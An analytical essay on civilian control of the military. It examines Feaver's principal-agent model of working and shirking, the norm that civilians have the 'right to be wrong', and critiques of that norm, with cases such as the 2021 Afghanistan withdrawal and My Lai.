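# Principled refusal, shirking and the civilian right to be wrong, in human and AI-run armed forces

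## The agency model of civilian control and the kinds of order it must cover

Civilian control of the military is the principle that elected officials, not officers, have the last word on a country's armed forces, including their size, what they buy and whom they fight. Few people in established democracies dispute the principle, but they disagree about what it requires in particular cases. An elected leader may order something foolish, cruel or illegal, and whoever receives the order has to decide what obedience requires. Principled refusal means openly declining, on legal or moral grounds, to carry out an order, without seeking advantage from the refusal. Scholars of civil-military relations disagree about whether such a refusal breaches civilian control or is part of it. The same question arises for forces in which AI systems carry out orders with few people in between.

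Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from *Armed Servants* (2003), by Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University. Feaver treats elected civilians as the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the military as the agent, the party that carries it out and may want something different.

### The civil-military problematique

*The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) gave an old problem its modern name. A society wants a military "strong enough to do anything the civilians ask them to" and "subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize them to do". These wishes conflict because an army that can beat a foreign enemy can probably also beat the people who pay for it. In Plato's *Republic*, as Owens recalled in *Civilian Rumsfeld* (2003), Socrates wants guardians who, like good guard dogs, are dangerous to enemies and gentle to friends.

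Drawing on Feaver's work, Blankshain (2020), in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*, describes dangers less obvious than a coup: a military can drain a society of resources, pull it into wars its people do not want, or resist civilian direction and pursue its own interests. Feaver built his theory for everyday friction of this last kind, in countries where nobody expects a coup.

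Before Feaver, the standard answer came from Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington proposed a bargain he called objective control, in which civilians leave officers free to run military affairs and officers stay out of politics. He relied on military professionalism to sustain it. The sociologist Morris Janowitz, writing in 1960, also relied on professionalism but thought it had to rest on values that soldiers share with the society around them. *Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's model for African democracies, points out that Huntington's argument may be circular. He defines the professional officer partly by his readiness to obey civilians, then uses professionalism to explain why officers obey. Treating the bargain as an incentive, with autonomy given in exchange for obedience, avoids the circularity but is already close to Feaver's model.

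### How the agency model works

Feaver's model starts with civilians delegating national defence to the military because of its expertise, which also makes the military hard to supervise. *Agency Theory* compares the civilian to a car owner who must take a mechanic's word about which repairs the car needs. A general who dislikes a proposed mission can overstate the number of troops it would take, and few politicians could detect the exaggeration.

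Feaver assumes that the general also has three preferences of his own: he wants honour, he wants policies that avoid risking lives needlessly and let him fight with overwhelming superiority, and he wants autonomy, which mostly means less civilian interference.

Civilians then choose how closely to monitor the military. The least intrusive methods are selecting officers carefully for promotion and relying on what Feaver calls fire alarms, outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who will draw attention to problems. Police patrols, which are audits, mandatory reports and investigative hearings, are more intrusive. Civilians can also write tight rules of engagement or take back a power they had delegated. Owens notes that the higher the cost of monitoring, the less intrusive it is likely to be.

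The military, in turn, chooses whether to work or to shirk. In Feaver's *Armed Servants* (p. 3), this choice depends on whether the military expects civilians to detect shirking and to punish it if they do. Those expectations depend on how far the two sides' preferences overlap and how strong each side is politically.

The second expectation is Feaver's main addition to the economists' version of the theory. Economists usually assume that a principal who catches an agent cheating will punish him. Feaver drops this assumption for armies (p. 56). Civilians can cut budgets, supervise more closely, force officers to retire at a lower rank, court-martial them or rebuke them publicly, but a weak president facing a popular general may choose to do none of these.

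In Owens's summary of the history that Feaver explains, civilians and officers wanted quite different things during the Cold War, but the military mostly worked because civilians could monitor it easily and officers expected punishment if they shirked. Officers remembered that the unpopular President Truman had fired General MacArthur, a national hero. In the 1990s civilians monitored the military intrusively, but it shirked anyway. Preferences had moved further apart, General Colin Powell was popular and politically skilled, and few officers believed that President Clinton, who had an awkward relationship with the armed forces, would punish them.

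### What counts as working and shirking

On page 61 of *Armed Servants*, which *Agency Theory* reproduces, Feaver lists what civilians want from a military that works. On the task itself, they want the military to do what they asked, using the method they asked for, if any. They also want it to put its full effort into the job and be reasonably competent to do it. In their relationship with the military, civilians want to make the key policy decisions in substance as well as in name, and to decide which decisions to leave to officers. They also want the military to avoid conduct that would weaken civilian supremacy in the long run, even while it carries out its orders.

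Shirking is any departure from this. In Feaver's sense, a military that works energetically toward goals its civilian principal does not share is shirking, even though the word suggests laziness in ordinary English. Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, describes a shirking agent as one that does the task according to its own preferences instead of the principal's.

Shirking is therefore a wide category. Owens names disobedience as its most obvious form and adds foot-dragging and leaks to the press. It also includes inflated estimates of threats and costs. Owens applied the theory to Donald Rumsfeld's Pentagon in 2003 and counted anonymous officers' criticism of the plan for postwar Iraq as shirking, a classification that does not depend on whether the criticism was sound.

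Motive does not affect whether an officer is shirking either. On a plain reading of page 61, an officer who stalls to protect a favourite weapons programme shirks, and so does one who openly refuses to shoot prisoners, because neither has done what the civilians asked. Critics object to using the same word for both. The definition rests on a norm that Feaver states on page 65: "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." Civilians may make bad decisions about defence, and the military must carry them out after giving its advice.

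Harnly, following the political scientist Deborah Avant, points out that the American military has two civilian principals, the president and Congress, who may want different things. If a president orders something that a statute forbids, an officer who works for one is shirking with respect to the other, and the definition of shirking alone doesn't settle which he should obey.

### A simple inequality

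Feaver's own model is a game with many moving parts. The following is a simplified illustration of its core, and not his formula. Let $b$ be what the agent gains by shirking, $p$ the chance that civilians catch and punish it, and $s$ the size of the punishment. The agent shirks when

$$b > p \times s$$

Suppose that $b = 2$, $p = 0.5$ and $s = 10$. The expected punishment is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, which is more than $b$, so the agent works. With the other numbers fixed, the agent starts to shirk once $p$ falls below 0.2.

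$p$ is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that civilians punish what they detect. Suppose, using invented numbers for the 1990s, that civilians detect 90% of shirking through intrusive monitoring but punish only 10% of what they detect. Then $p = 0.09$, the expected punishment is 0.9, and the agent still shirks. More monitoring would hardly help, because even perfect detection would raise the expected punishment only to 1.

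An officer who refuses openly is certain to be detected, so if civilians punish half of what they detect, his expected punishment is 5. If he drags his feet instead, and civilians notice foot-dragging 30% of the time, then $p = 0.15$ and his expected punishment is 1.5, which is less than his gain of 2. An agent who weighs only these quantities will stall quietly and never refuse openly. When an officer does refuse openly, either the stakes for him are much larger than 2 or he is moved by something that a narrow reading of $b$ leaves out, such as conscience. Feaver allows for this on page 64, where he treats the honour ethic as one of the things that shape military preferences, and one that can mute the impulse to shirk. Honour can presumably also make an officer less willing to obey a shameful order.

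In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer, a law professor and retired Army lawyer, lists several weaknesses of the agency model. It assumes rational actors, treats many individuals as a single "military", and leaves out personal relationships and reputations. It fits badly with posts such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's senior military adviser), whose role is partly military and partly political. It also gives no usable guidance to a general who receives a troubling order, though Maurer acknowledges that Feaver never meant it to.

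Civilians do not outgun the army, so Feaver grants on page 90 that they can punish it only if it is willing to accept punishment, and he confines the theory to countries where that willingness exists. *Agency Theory* disputes this restriction and suggests that weak civilian governments can rely on sanctions from regional bodies such as the African Union, but it concedes that the African Union's action against Mauritania after the 2005 coup did not reverse the coup. Feaver's restriction looks right, or nearly so, because unless the army already accepts civilian authority to some degree, the punishment $s$ can be only as severe as the army will tolerate.

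Feaver has since given norms more weight. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judged that he had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice" in the 1996 article. He wrote that thirty years of American experience had shown how much norms matter and how heavily the right to be wrong strains military professionalism.

### Four classes of order

How much strain there is depends very much on the kind of order. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, separates the question "can we?", which includes legal and practical limits, from the question "should we?" Officers and their superiors face both. Dividing orders first by legality and then by the kind of objection gives four classes.

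The civilian right to be wrong covers orders that are lawful but unwise. In Huntington's extreme example, a statesman decides on a war that the soldier knows could lead to national catastrophe. The soldier, having given his opinion, must "make the best of a bad situation", in words that Maurer quotes. Most cases are less dramatic. In 2013 the US Air Force wanted to retire its A-10 attack aircraft, expecting to save $4.2 billion by fiscal year 2019, but Congress prohibited it. As Harnly recounts, many of the members who objected had Air Force bases in their states and districts, and the prohibition was still in the legislation eight years later. The Air Force kept the aircraft, although it thought the decision was wrong.

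Other orders are lawful but arguably immoral, such as an order to clear a mostly peaceful protest with troops under a statute that permits it. The officer objects on moral grounds rather than because the plan will fail. Introducing a collection of articles on civil-military relations, Feaver (2015) described one contributor's subject as orders that "might be legal" but violate an officer's sense of professional duty. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience and Resignation* reports continuing disagreement among both academics and soldiers about what officers should do with such orders.

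An order is disputed if, when a commander gives it, competent lawyers disagree about whether it is legal. Maurer builds his article around such a case, in which a president orders troops into American cities and the Justice and Defense Departments give a hypothetical General Arthur contradictory legal advice. The general is not a judge, and no court will rule before he has to act. Huntington thought that such an officer owes the statesman's view a "considerable presumption of validity". Maurer doubts that this presumption resolves the problem now that commanders have their own staff lawyers. He cites reports from November 2025 that a senior military lawyer had raised legal concerns about US strikes on boats.

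The last class is manifestly unlawful orders, which a person of ordinary sense and understanding would recognise as illegal. The textbook case is an order to kill prisoners. A recent candidate comes from the same boat campaign, in an attack off Venezuela in which American forces struck a boat and then struck again at the survivors. *The Duty to Disobey Unlawful Orders* (Orpett, Rosenblatt and Vokey, 2025) took up the case after legal analysts had called the second strike clearly unlawful. The analysts' judgement is not a court ruling, but it shows how a single campaign can produce orders of two different classes.

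Some orders fall between these classes. For instance, every competent lawyer would consider an order unlawful if it exceeded a commander's authority under an obscure statute, but a corporal would see nothing odd in it. Such an order is neither disputed nor manifestly unlawful. The main practical question is whether the corporal can reach a lawyer in time.

### What an objecting officer can do

Disobedience is only one response to a bad order, and a late one. In rough order of severity, the possibilities are these:

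1. Advice. The officer tells the civilian, normally before the decision, that the plan is mistaken and why.
2. Written protest. He puts the objection on record inside the chain of command, and obeys.
3. Request for relief or resignation. He asks to leave the post or the service, and someone else carries out the order.
4. Public dissent. He takes the objection to the press, to the public or to political opponents of the policy.
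5. Delay. He accepts the order and carries it out slowly, or in a way that defeats its purpose.
6. Open refusal. He says that he will not do it, and takes the consequences.
7. Resistance. He acts to stop others from carrying out the order, or to change the outcome himself.

Officers seem to underuse the options at the top of the list. Wong and Lovelace, of the US Army War College, argued in *Knowing When to Salute* (2008) that many senior officers wrongly believe that when they meet a bad policy, they can only carry it out silently, resign or retire. They thought officers had many ways to widen the debate, and should choose among them based on how receptive the civilians are and how much danger the policy poses to national security.

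Opinion is divided on resignation. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) distinguishes early retirement, which lets an officer leave quietly, from resignation on principle, which he uses to influence what happens next. It found no active-duty American general or admiral who had resigned on principle in the previous twenty years. In November 2025, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the Joint Chiefs' top lawyer, reportedly advised their chairman that a commander who determines he has received an unlawful order should request retirement rather than resign in protest, which people could take as a political act (Bertrand and Cohen, *Top lawyer for military joint chiefs told chairman that officers should retire*). Maurer notes that a president can decline to accept a resignation, so an officer does not fully control whether he can resign.

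Real cases also fall between the steps. In 2020 the acting Secretary of the Navy fired Captain Brett Crozier, who commanded the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, for going around his chain of command to warn senior civilians about COVID-19 on board. Crozier's warning went beyond advice through channels, but he addressed it to the government, not the public. *Frameworks for Dissent and Principled Resignation in the US Military* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2020) used the affair to introduce dissent, resignation and disobedience as separate choices.

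Delay ranks fifth, above public dissent, though it may seem mild because it causes no scene. A dissenter can still carry out the civilians' decision, whereas an officer who stalls quietly replaces it with his own. The historian Richard Kohn, quoted by Blankshain, describes officers who fail to implement decisions, or implement them "in such a way as to stymie their intent". He stresses that this need not be demonstrably illegal.

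Under Feaver's definition on page 61, advice is plainly working, and written protest followed by obedience almost certainly is too. Delay, open refusal and resistance are shirking. Resignation and public dissent are harder to place, because they may leave the order intact and still weaken civilian supremacy over time. The definition doesn't distinguish refusal from resistance, though they affect civilian authority very differently. A general who refuses to deploy his troops leaves the president free to find another general, while one who blocks the replacement has taken the decision for himself. The extreme case of resistance is a coup, which Feaver calls "the ultimate in shirking" on page 293.

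## The case that civilians have the right to be wrong

Feaver writes on page 65 of *Armed Servants* that civilians in a democracy have the right to be wrong. This is a claim about authority, and he doesn't argue that politicians make better decisions about war than generals do. In a passage that Blankshain quotes, Feaver describes democratic theory as holding that "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". So the norm matters most when the officer knows more than the politician and the politician is about to make a mistake, since generals don't need a norm to carry out plans they like.

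Four arguments support it, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject the others.

### Accountability to voters

Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn made the first argument in a 2021 article, which the National Defense University's *Civil-Military Module Discussion Questions* reprints for senior officers. They argue that voters delegate authority to politicians, who delegate some of it to the military. The electorate is therefore "the ultimate principal", and civilian authority comes from the voters' power to choose and remove politicians.

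Voters can remove a president who is wrong about a war. If a general could veto the president's decision, voters would have no one to punish when the veto turned out to be wrong, because they can't remove a general.

A politician's worry about re-election, which officers find distasteful, also makes him accountable. Officers often answer that politicians are thinking about the next election while the military is thinking about the country. Feaver and Kohn have heard this from senior officers "countless times" and think it lacks self-awareness. Officers have narrow interests of their own, which come from their service, their current post or a limited career. Because they never face the voters, they can sincerely mistake these interests for the nation's.

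The strength of this argument depends on how well elections punish bad decisions about defence, and they often do it badly. A president in his last term will not face the voters again. Maurer describes a president who cares nothing for his legacy, re-election or impeachment, and who since 2024 has had immunity from prosecution for most official acts. Few outside checks on such a president remain. Voters are not firmly attached to the norm either. In surveys, many Americans say they would let generals overrule a president on the use of force. These are reasons to think that civilians are poorly accountable, but they don't make officers any more accountable.

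### How much risk to run

A general can estimate how likely a smaller force is to lose a province, but his training doesn't qualify him to judge how many lives the province is worth, or whether the money for a larger force would do more good in hospitals.

A simplified calculation separates the two questions. Suppose the generals estimate that a withdrawal would raise the chance of an enemy takeover by 40 percentage points. Let $L$ be the loss if the takeover happens and $C$ the cost of staying. Withdrawal makes sense if

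$$0.4 \times L < C$$

If a takeover would be twice as bad as staying, the left side is $0.8C$ and the president should withdraw. If it would be three times as bad, the left side is $1.2C$ and he should stay. The military estimate is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how much the country cares about $L$ and $C$, and officers have no special authority on that.

Liang, in *Celebrating the Civilian's Right to be Wrong on Military Matters*, cites the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory. Any commander would prefer not to have Russian aircraft overhead. Intelligence officers value the information the American flights collect, and European allies wanted the treaty to survive. Someone has to weigh secrecy, information and alliances against each other. Liang concludes that elected officials must be free to gamble with the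 nation's security, and that they lose this freedom if overriding military advice is treated as a mistake in itself.

Feaver has applied the norm to a decision he disliked. In *Foreign Policy President's Wrong Is His Right* (2011), he argued that President Obama's timetable for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan made no military sense because it interrupted the next summer's fighting season. The only explanation he could find was the election that autumn. He still thought Obama was within his rights. The military could say that the plan was risky, but the president could "accept this risk and impose it on them".

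The argument from risk covers only disagreements about $L$ and $C$, but a civilian can also be wrong about the 40 points. If he insists that a bridge will carry tanks and the engineers say it won't, he isn't making a value judgement, so his right to overrule them has to rest on accountability alone. In practice, disagreements about values and facts are hard to separate, partly because officers disagree about the facts too. Feaver and Kohn recall that when President George W. Bush was considering whether to send more troops to Iraq in 2006, some distinguished military advisers supported the idea and others opposed it.

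### Obedience that depends on agreement

An armed force that obeys only when it agrees is not under anyone's control. Suppose a president and his generals agree about 95 decisions out of 100, and the generals carry out those 95 and ignore the other five. The military obeys 95% of the president's orders, but those orders make no difference, because every outcome is the one the generals would have chosen anyway.

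Generals who refuse only in the gravest disagreements would leave the president in control of small matters and decide the largest ones themselves. Feaver and Kohn expect that if threats to resign became normal, presidents would promote pliable officers and consult them less candidly. Threats to disobey would presumably have the same effect.

This argument is decisive against refusing orders out of disagreement, but much weaker against refusing them because they are illegal. An army that rejects illegal orders and obeys all others, including many it thinks stupid, is still under civilian control in the sense that matters here.

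### Who judges the limits

The remaining argument is that people who hold the weapons should not also decide where their own obedience ends. Feaver and Kohn object to moral refusal partly because personal moral standards are "highly subjective" and vary from one officer to the next. Conscientious generals might each set a different limit, and neither the president nor the voters would know those limits in advance. A general who sets his limit in the wrong place may be hard to correct, because he commands the troops.

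General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Trump and Biden, made a similar point to the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. In testimony that Maurer reproduces, he said that holding political leaders accountable is the job of the people, Congress and the judiciary, and "not the job of the military".

Taken strictly, the argument would rule out all refusal, even of illegal orders, because the officer who receives an order must judge whether it is legal. But refusal on legal grounds has a safeguard that refusal on conscience lacks, since other people wrote the law and a court can later rule that the officer misread it. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer public standards to private ones, but it only weakly supports unconditional obedience.

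### Huntington's soldier and Cohen's statesman

Huntington reached a similar rule about obedience for a different reason. In *The Soldier and the State* (p. 76), he argued that standards of political wisdom are too subjective for an officer to prove that his political judgement is better than the statesman's, so the officer must accept the statesman's superior political wisdom as a fact. This is why Huntington's soldier must still fight a disastrous war that he advised against.

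Feaver and Kohn say explicitly that civilian authority does not come from "some superior wisdom". When the leader is plainly a fool, Huntington's officer has to keep presuming, against the evidence, that the leader knows better, while Feaver's officer can think what he likes about the president and still obey him. This makes Feaver's version stronger, but it depends on elections. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* quotes Huntington's line that professional officers serve "any civilian group which secures legitimate authority within the state", and such a group need not be democratic.

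Huntington and Feaver also disagree about how far down civilian authority reaches. Huntington leaves operations and tactics to officers. Feaver argues in *The Irony of American Civil-Military Relations* (2015) that civilians decide which decisions to delegate and can choose differently from one case to the next. On this view, a president who micromanages may be unwise, but he is within his rights, so the right to be wrong extends to tactics.

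Eliot Cohen, a military historian and political scientist, goes further and thinks civilians *should* intrude. His book *Supreme Command* (2002) studies Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion as war leaders. Each held what Cohen calls an "unequal dialogue" with his generals rather than simply dictating to them. In such a dialogue, according to the Claremont Review of Books article "Supreme Command", both sides speak bluntly, often contentiously, and nobody doubts that the civilian has the final say.

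Cohen gave this example in a PBS NewsHour interview, *Conversation Supreme Command*. In January 1941 Churchill read a report on an exercise simulating a German invasion of Britain, in which the Germans had done well. He demanded to know how many ships and aircraft the planners had given the Germans, what losses they had assumed, and where the invaders got their fuel. These were the kind of questions a staff officer might ask, and they bore on a decision the war cabinet was about to make. It had to decide whether it could spare tanks for North Africa, which depended on how likely an invasion was to succeed.

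Churchill also had to decide whether British bombers should drop chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. He could not simply defer to the military, because its officers disagreed. Bomber commanders wanted to use chaff to reduce their losses over Germany, while the officers in charge of Britain's air defence feared that the Germans would copy the tactic.

Cohen's claim is partly empirical, since he thinks probing by politicians makes generals better. His evidence is suggestive at best, because he chose four famous statesmen. When the interviewer raised this, he answered that ordinary leaders can ask basic questions too, and that Lincoln had only about a month of military service and had never heard a shot fired in anger. He also argued that civilians had questioned General Westmoreland too little about the ground war in the south of Vietnam. Under Feaver's norm, civilians would have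 the right to probe even if probing usually did harm, though Cohen's advice would then be bad.

Cohen and Feaver both expect more of officers than Huntington did. Maurer writes that, on a strict reading of Huntington, an officer with doubts about a domestic deployment would say nothing about its wisdom to the press or Congress, offer workable options and carry out whichever the president chose. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal argues that Huntington has taught officers to wait for clear guidance, when politics requires them to discuss and debate with civilian leaders.

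### Advice and illegal orders

The norm leaves plenty of room for argument before a decision. Feaver and Kohn want officers to practise "speaking up, not speaking out", which means telling the president what he needs to hear, in private and before he has decided. Officers must also present options they dislike, because a civilian who sees only the military's favourite plan has no real choice. If Congress asks for their personal professional opinion, they must give it, even when the White House would prefer they didn't.

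Civilians also have duties, which in Feaver's 2015 article include hearing unwelcome advice and not misrepresenting it in public. But a civilian who neglects these duties keeps his authority. Feaver and Kohn say that even if a president never consulted the military, it must obey his decision as long as the decision is legal.

That proviso is Feaver's answer on illegal orders. He and Kohn write that the thousands of American military leaders they have engaged on the subject all understand that the military "must resist, even disobey, illegal orders". Officers who are unsure can ask lawyers in the Defense and Justice Departments. Feaver and Kohn dismiss as a myth the belief, expressed by several chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, that the duty to disobey also covers immoral or unethical orders. They write that "the only criterion that allows for disobedience is illegality".

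The right to be wrong does not cover an order to shoot prisoners, and critics who say the norm would require obedience to one have misread it. They have a better case against the vocabulary, because an officer who refuses that order does what Feaver's norm requires but still fits his definition of a shirker.

### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

President Biden's decision in April 2021 to withdraw all American troops from Afghanistan was lawful, but senior officers thought it harmful. Milley and General Frank McKenzie, who led US Central Command, told the Senate that September that they had favoured keeping 2,500 to 3,500 troops in the country, according to CNN's *Milley, McKenzie Say, We Assessed That 2,500-3,500 Troops Should Stay* (2021). Good Morning America reported that McKenzie had also thought a withdrawal would inevitably lead to the collapse of the Afghan army and eventually the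 government, both of which fell in August 2021.

At the hearing Senator Tom Cotton asked Milley why he hadn't resigned. Milley called resignation over rejected advice "an incredible act of political defiance", according to Mediaite's *Mark Milley Rejects Tom Cotton's Suggestion to Resign Over Afghanistan Debacle*. He said that the country "doesn't want generals figuring out what orders we're going to accept". Like Feaver and Kohn, he made an exception for illegal orders, saying that in that case "we're in a different place", as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Tom Cotton To General Milley*.

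McKenzie's forecast was accurate, but it doesn't follow that Biden chose wrongly. According to the Washington Examiner, Milley also testified that anything short of a complete withdrawal would have meant war with the Taliban again, so people would have died under the generals' plan too. In an exchange published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, he accepted that Afghanistan would probably have ended up the same way whether the Americans left earlier or later.

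The generals' record on the war was also poor. The Army Times opinion piece *Presidents refusing advice of generals is nothing new and often benefits America* (2021), by a veteran of the war, points out that General David Petraeus, who called Biden's decision a mistake, was claiming as early as 2012 that the war was on the right track.

This is what we would expect from the argument from risk. The officers knew more about the Afghan army, and the president had to decide whether preventing its collapse was worth an open-ended war. The case gives less support to the appeal to accountability. Biden had told an interviewer in August that his military advisers were "split", and The Week's *Are the generals undercutting Biden like they undercut Trump?* contrasted this with the generals' account. Voters can't judge a president for overruling his generals if they don't know he did. They also never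 gave a direct verdict on Biden's decision, because he dropped out of the 2024 election.

Afghanistan is a fairly easy test of the norm, since reasonable people could defend either choice. The norm would also require obedience to a lawful decision that nobody could defend.

### Those who die of the error

On 26 August 2021 a bomber killed thirteen American service members at Abbey Gate, an entrance to Kabul airport. A right to make mistakes is easy to grant to someone who suffers the consequences himself. A president who makes a mistake about a war may lose an election, but the people who carry out his decision may die. How can his right to be wrong oblige them to obey?

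Milley told Cotton that the troops at Abbey Gate could not choose to resign, and neither could his father at Iwo Jima, so he would not resign either. This is a moving reason for a general to stay at his post, but it strengthens the objection, because the people with the least choice run the greatest risk.

The objection doesn't support letting the generals decide, however. If the Joint Chiefs made the decision instead of the president, the marines at the gate would still have no veto, and they would lose the small say they had by voting in presidential elections. If soldiers could veto orders that risked their lives, they could veto those of generals as well as presidents, and no army could fight. Refusing to carry out a withdrawal would also have endangered other soldiers in the renewed war that Milley expected.

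Soldiers are entitled to a serious effort from the person who sends them. Writing about the troops who would remain in Afghanistan after Obama's drawdown, Feaver asked whether the president had given them a convincing reason to go on risking their lives, and whether they believed he was as committed as he was asking them to be. Feaver thought Obama would not have met his own obligations under democratic theory until the answers were satisfactory. But only voters can enforce those obligations, and most voters aren't in danger.

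Even this answer is weak when applied to some people. A volunteer agrees in advance to let others decide where he fights, but a conscript never agreed to that. Afghans who lived with the result of the withdrawal had no vote in the United States. This objection is a strong reason to ask a great deal of civilians before they decide, but it doesn't justify letting officers overrule them.

### The strain on military professionalism

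Feaver acknowledged the strain in *Right or Wrong?*, a retrospective first published in 2024, but he still calls the norm the principal one for democracies. He asks scholars to help strengthen the other norms that build trust between civilians and officers.

The strain arises because an officer who thinks a lawful plan will fail still has to carry it out well, whereas a surgeon who thinks an operation will harm the patient can usually decline to perform it. Monitoring and punishment can get the officer to turn up, but they do little to secure full effort or candid advice if he thinks his superiors are reckless or dishonest. For those, civilians depend on his trust, which they can destroy even while acting within their rights.

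The retrospective has drawn a hostile reply, *Unmasking the Wolf*, by Agese, a pseudonymous writer who describes himself as a retired Army officer. Agese accuses Feaver of partisanship against President Trump and of suggesting military pushback "short of a coup". He quotes only those few words of the passage, so his essay is a poor guide to what Feaver meant. He argues that an officer may advise and obey, disobey an illegal order, resign, or speak out and expect dismissal, and that nothing in the Constitution permits "calibrated pushback". Feaver and Kohn took a similar but stricter position in 2021, when they also discouraged resigning and speaking out.

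## The case that principled refusal is not shirking

Critics of agency theory think it should distinguish an officer who refuses to shoot prisoners from a colonel who drags out a review to save his service's favourite aircraft.

The distinction between working and shirking is awkward even when nobody's conscience is involved. In The Strategy Bridge's *Professional Disobedience* (2017), the philosopher Pauline Shanks Kaurin retells a D-Day story about two junior US naval officers who saw every tank launch around them fail. Without asking permission, they kept their own tanks on board and carried them toward the shore, looking for a place where the tanks were needed and could land. When civilians want a job done by a particular method, they count a change of method as shirking, yet these officers served the purpose of their orders better than strict compliance would have. Feaver could reply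 that his theory is about what civilians ask for, and no civilian had specified how to land a tank, but that reply doesn't help with the prisoners.

### Critical obedience

Shanks Kaurin, who has taught military ethics at the US Naval War College, proposed a replacement in her book *On Obedience* (2020). She starts by separating obedience from compliance. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Obedience with Pauline Shanks Kaurin*, she defines obedience as intentionally and voluntarily carrying out the orders of someone who represents legitimate political authority. Compliance is doing what one is told, whoever gives the order and for whatever reason. A soldier who goes along out of fear, or because it is easiest, is complying.

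Shanks Kaurin treats obedience and disobedience as a continuum, "a range of intention and action" in her book's phrase. An officer may carry out an order eagerly, question it first, carry out only part of it or refuse it, for good or bad reasons. Feaver divides actions into working and shirking and leaves intention out. The two accounts therefore disagree about obedience as well as refusal. A lieutenant who does exactly as he is told out of fear is working, in Feaver's sense, but Shanks Kaurin sees no virtue in what he does.

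She recommends critical obedience, which requires the officer to deliberate before acting. He asks whether the order has a just cause, whether the harm is proportionate and whether the order has a reasonable chance of success. She borrows these tests from just war theory. He also compares the order with the standards of his community of practice, a group with a shared history and norms, such as the military profession. He must then be able to explain his decision to that community, especially if he decides to disobey. She gives the British military's "reasonable challenge" as an example of such a procedure in use.

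In the 2017 essay, Shanks Kaurin says that an officer who refuses an order must appeal to the ethical norms of military professionalism, not to his personal morality. She quotes General Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, who called for "disciplined disobedience" to achieve the larger purpose of a mission, and added that the person who disobeys "must be morally and ethically correct". Milley's condition is hard to apply, because an officer usually finds out only afterwards whether he was correct.

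Shanks Kaurin argues that soldiers can decide where their limits are before they go into combat, because the moral dilemmas of war are old and predictable. They can also rehearse those decisions as they rehearse everything else. She is answering the objection that soldiers under fire have no time to deliberate. She points to My Lai, the Vietnamese village where American soldiers massacred civilians in 1968. Some of Lieutenant Calley's men refused to take part, which shows that there was time to think. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, put himself between the villagers and the troops.

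Thompson refused to take part, but he also acted to stop other soldiers. That is resistance, and a continuum doesn't show where refusal turns into resistance. The distinction hardly matters at My Lai, since Thompson was plainly right to do both, but it matters a great deal when a general who has refused an order considers taking further action against the president who gave it.

### Who holds the weapons

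Jim Golby, a scholar of civil-military relations at the University of Texas, admired Shanks Kaurin's *On Obedience* but found its treatment of power badly incomplete. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing On Obedience*, he credits her with an "implied critique" of Feaver's two categories. But he objects to her eighth chapter, which describes obedience as a negotiation between the person giving an order and the person receiving it. She seems to assume that the person giving the order has more power, whereas an army has more power than a president because it has the weapons. The historian Richard Kohn made the underlying point in *Comment on Professor Yoo, Administration of War* (2009) that people with the power to coerce have at least the potential to control society.

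Golby thinks that Shanks Kaurin ultimately answers Plato's question about who guards the guardians by saying that they will guard themselves, through education and practice in good judgement. He doubts that education is enough. His example is Colonel Jessup, the Marine officer in the film *A Few Good Men*, whom Shanks Kaurin uses to illustrate unthinking obedience. Golby points out that Jessup ignores civilian authority whenever it is directed at him. Jessup's real fault is his belief that he understands the common good in a way no civilian could, and a negotiation in which he holds the weapons would encourage that belief.

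The two also disagree about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 held back a warning of incoming American missiles because he suspected, correctly, that the system had malfunctioned. Shanks Kaurin praises his judgement. Golby asks whether anyone should want one man to make such a decision alone when he had time to consult others, and accuses Petrov of "unbridled arrogance". This seems harsh, since Petrov was judging whether a machine was working, not whether his country should go to war. But Golby is right that the story seems different if we don't know how it ends.

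His best argument concerns the test of a reasonable chance of success. Officers may have some skill at predicting how a battle will turn out, but they have no special insight into the common good. An officer who applied the test late in the Vietnam War might have saved lives by refusing to continue, but another might have used it to justify delay or defiance before D-Day. The test would let officers decline lawful wars they expect to lose, a judgement that the right to be wrong leaves to civilians.

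Golby's reply is much weaker against a refusal to commit a crime. An officer who won't shoot prisoners needs no private theory of the common good, and his refusal puts no armed pressure on the president. How much power a refusal carries, though, depends mostly on whether someone else can step in. If a mob is storming the legislature and the only commander nearby declines to send troops, his inaction may settle who governs the country.

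### Principled agents

Jeff Donnithorne's *Four Guardians* (2018) stays closer to Feaver by keeping the principal and the agent, but Donnithorne doubts that self-interest explains most of what the agent does. The American Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have a culture, a set of beliefs about what the service is for and how it should fight. In an earlier article, *Principled Agents*, Donnithorne describes the four services as "making sense of policy ambiguity through their own cultural logic".

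Suppose a president orders "a stronger presence" in some region. An admiral sends ships, an Air Force general asks for bases, and each believes he has done what the president wanted. An analyst who looks only at incentives might conclude that both were protecting their budgets. Donnithorne would say that they sincerely read a vague order the way their services had taught them.

Golby reviewed this book too, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians* sets out Donnithorne's three complaints against agency theory. Feaver doesn't distinguish giving advice from carrying out a decision. He asks only whether the military complies, when *how* it complies may matter more. And he treats the military as a single agent, though its four services want different things.

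Donnithorne addresses the first complaint with the idea of implementation slack, the room that a service gets to carry out a policy in its own way. Civilians and officers bargain over this slack while the officers are still advising. A general may accept a policy he dislikes in return for looser supervision later. When he then appears to shirk, he may be using freedom that the civilians gave him in that bargain.

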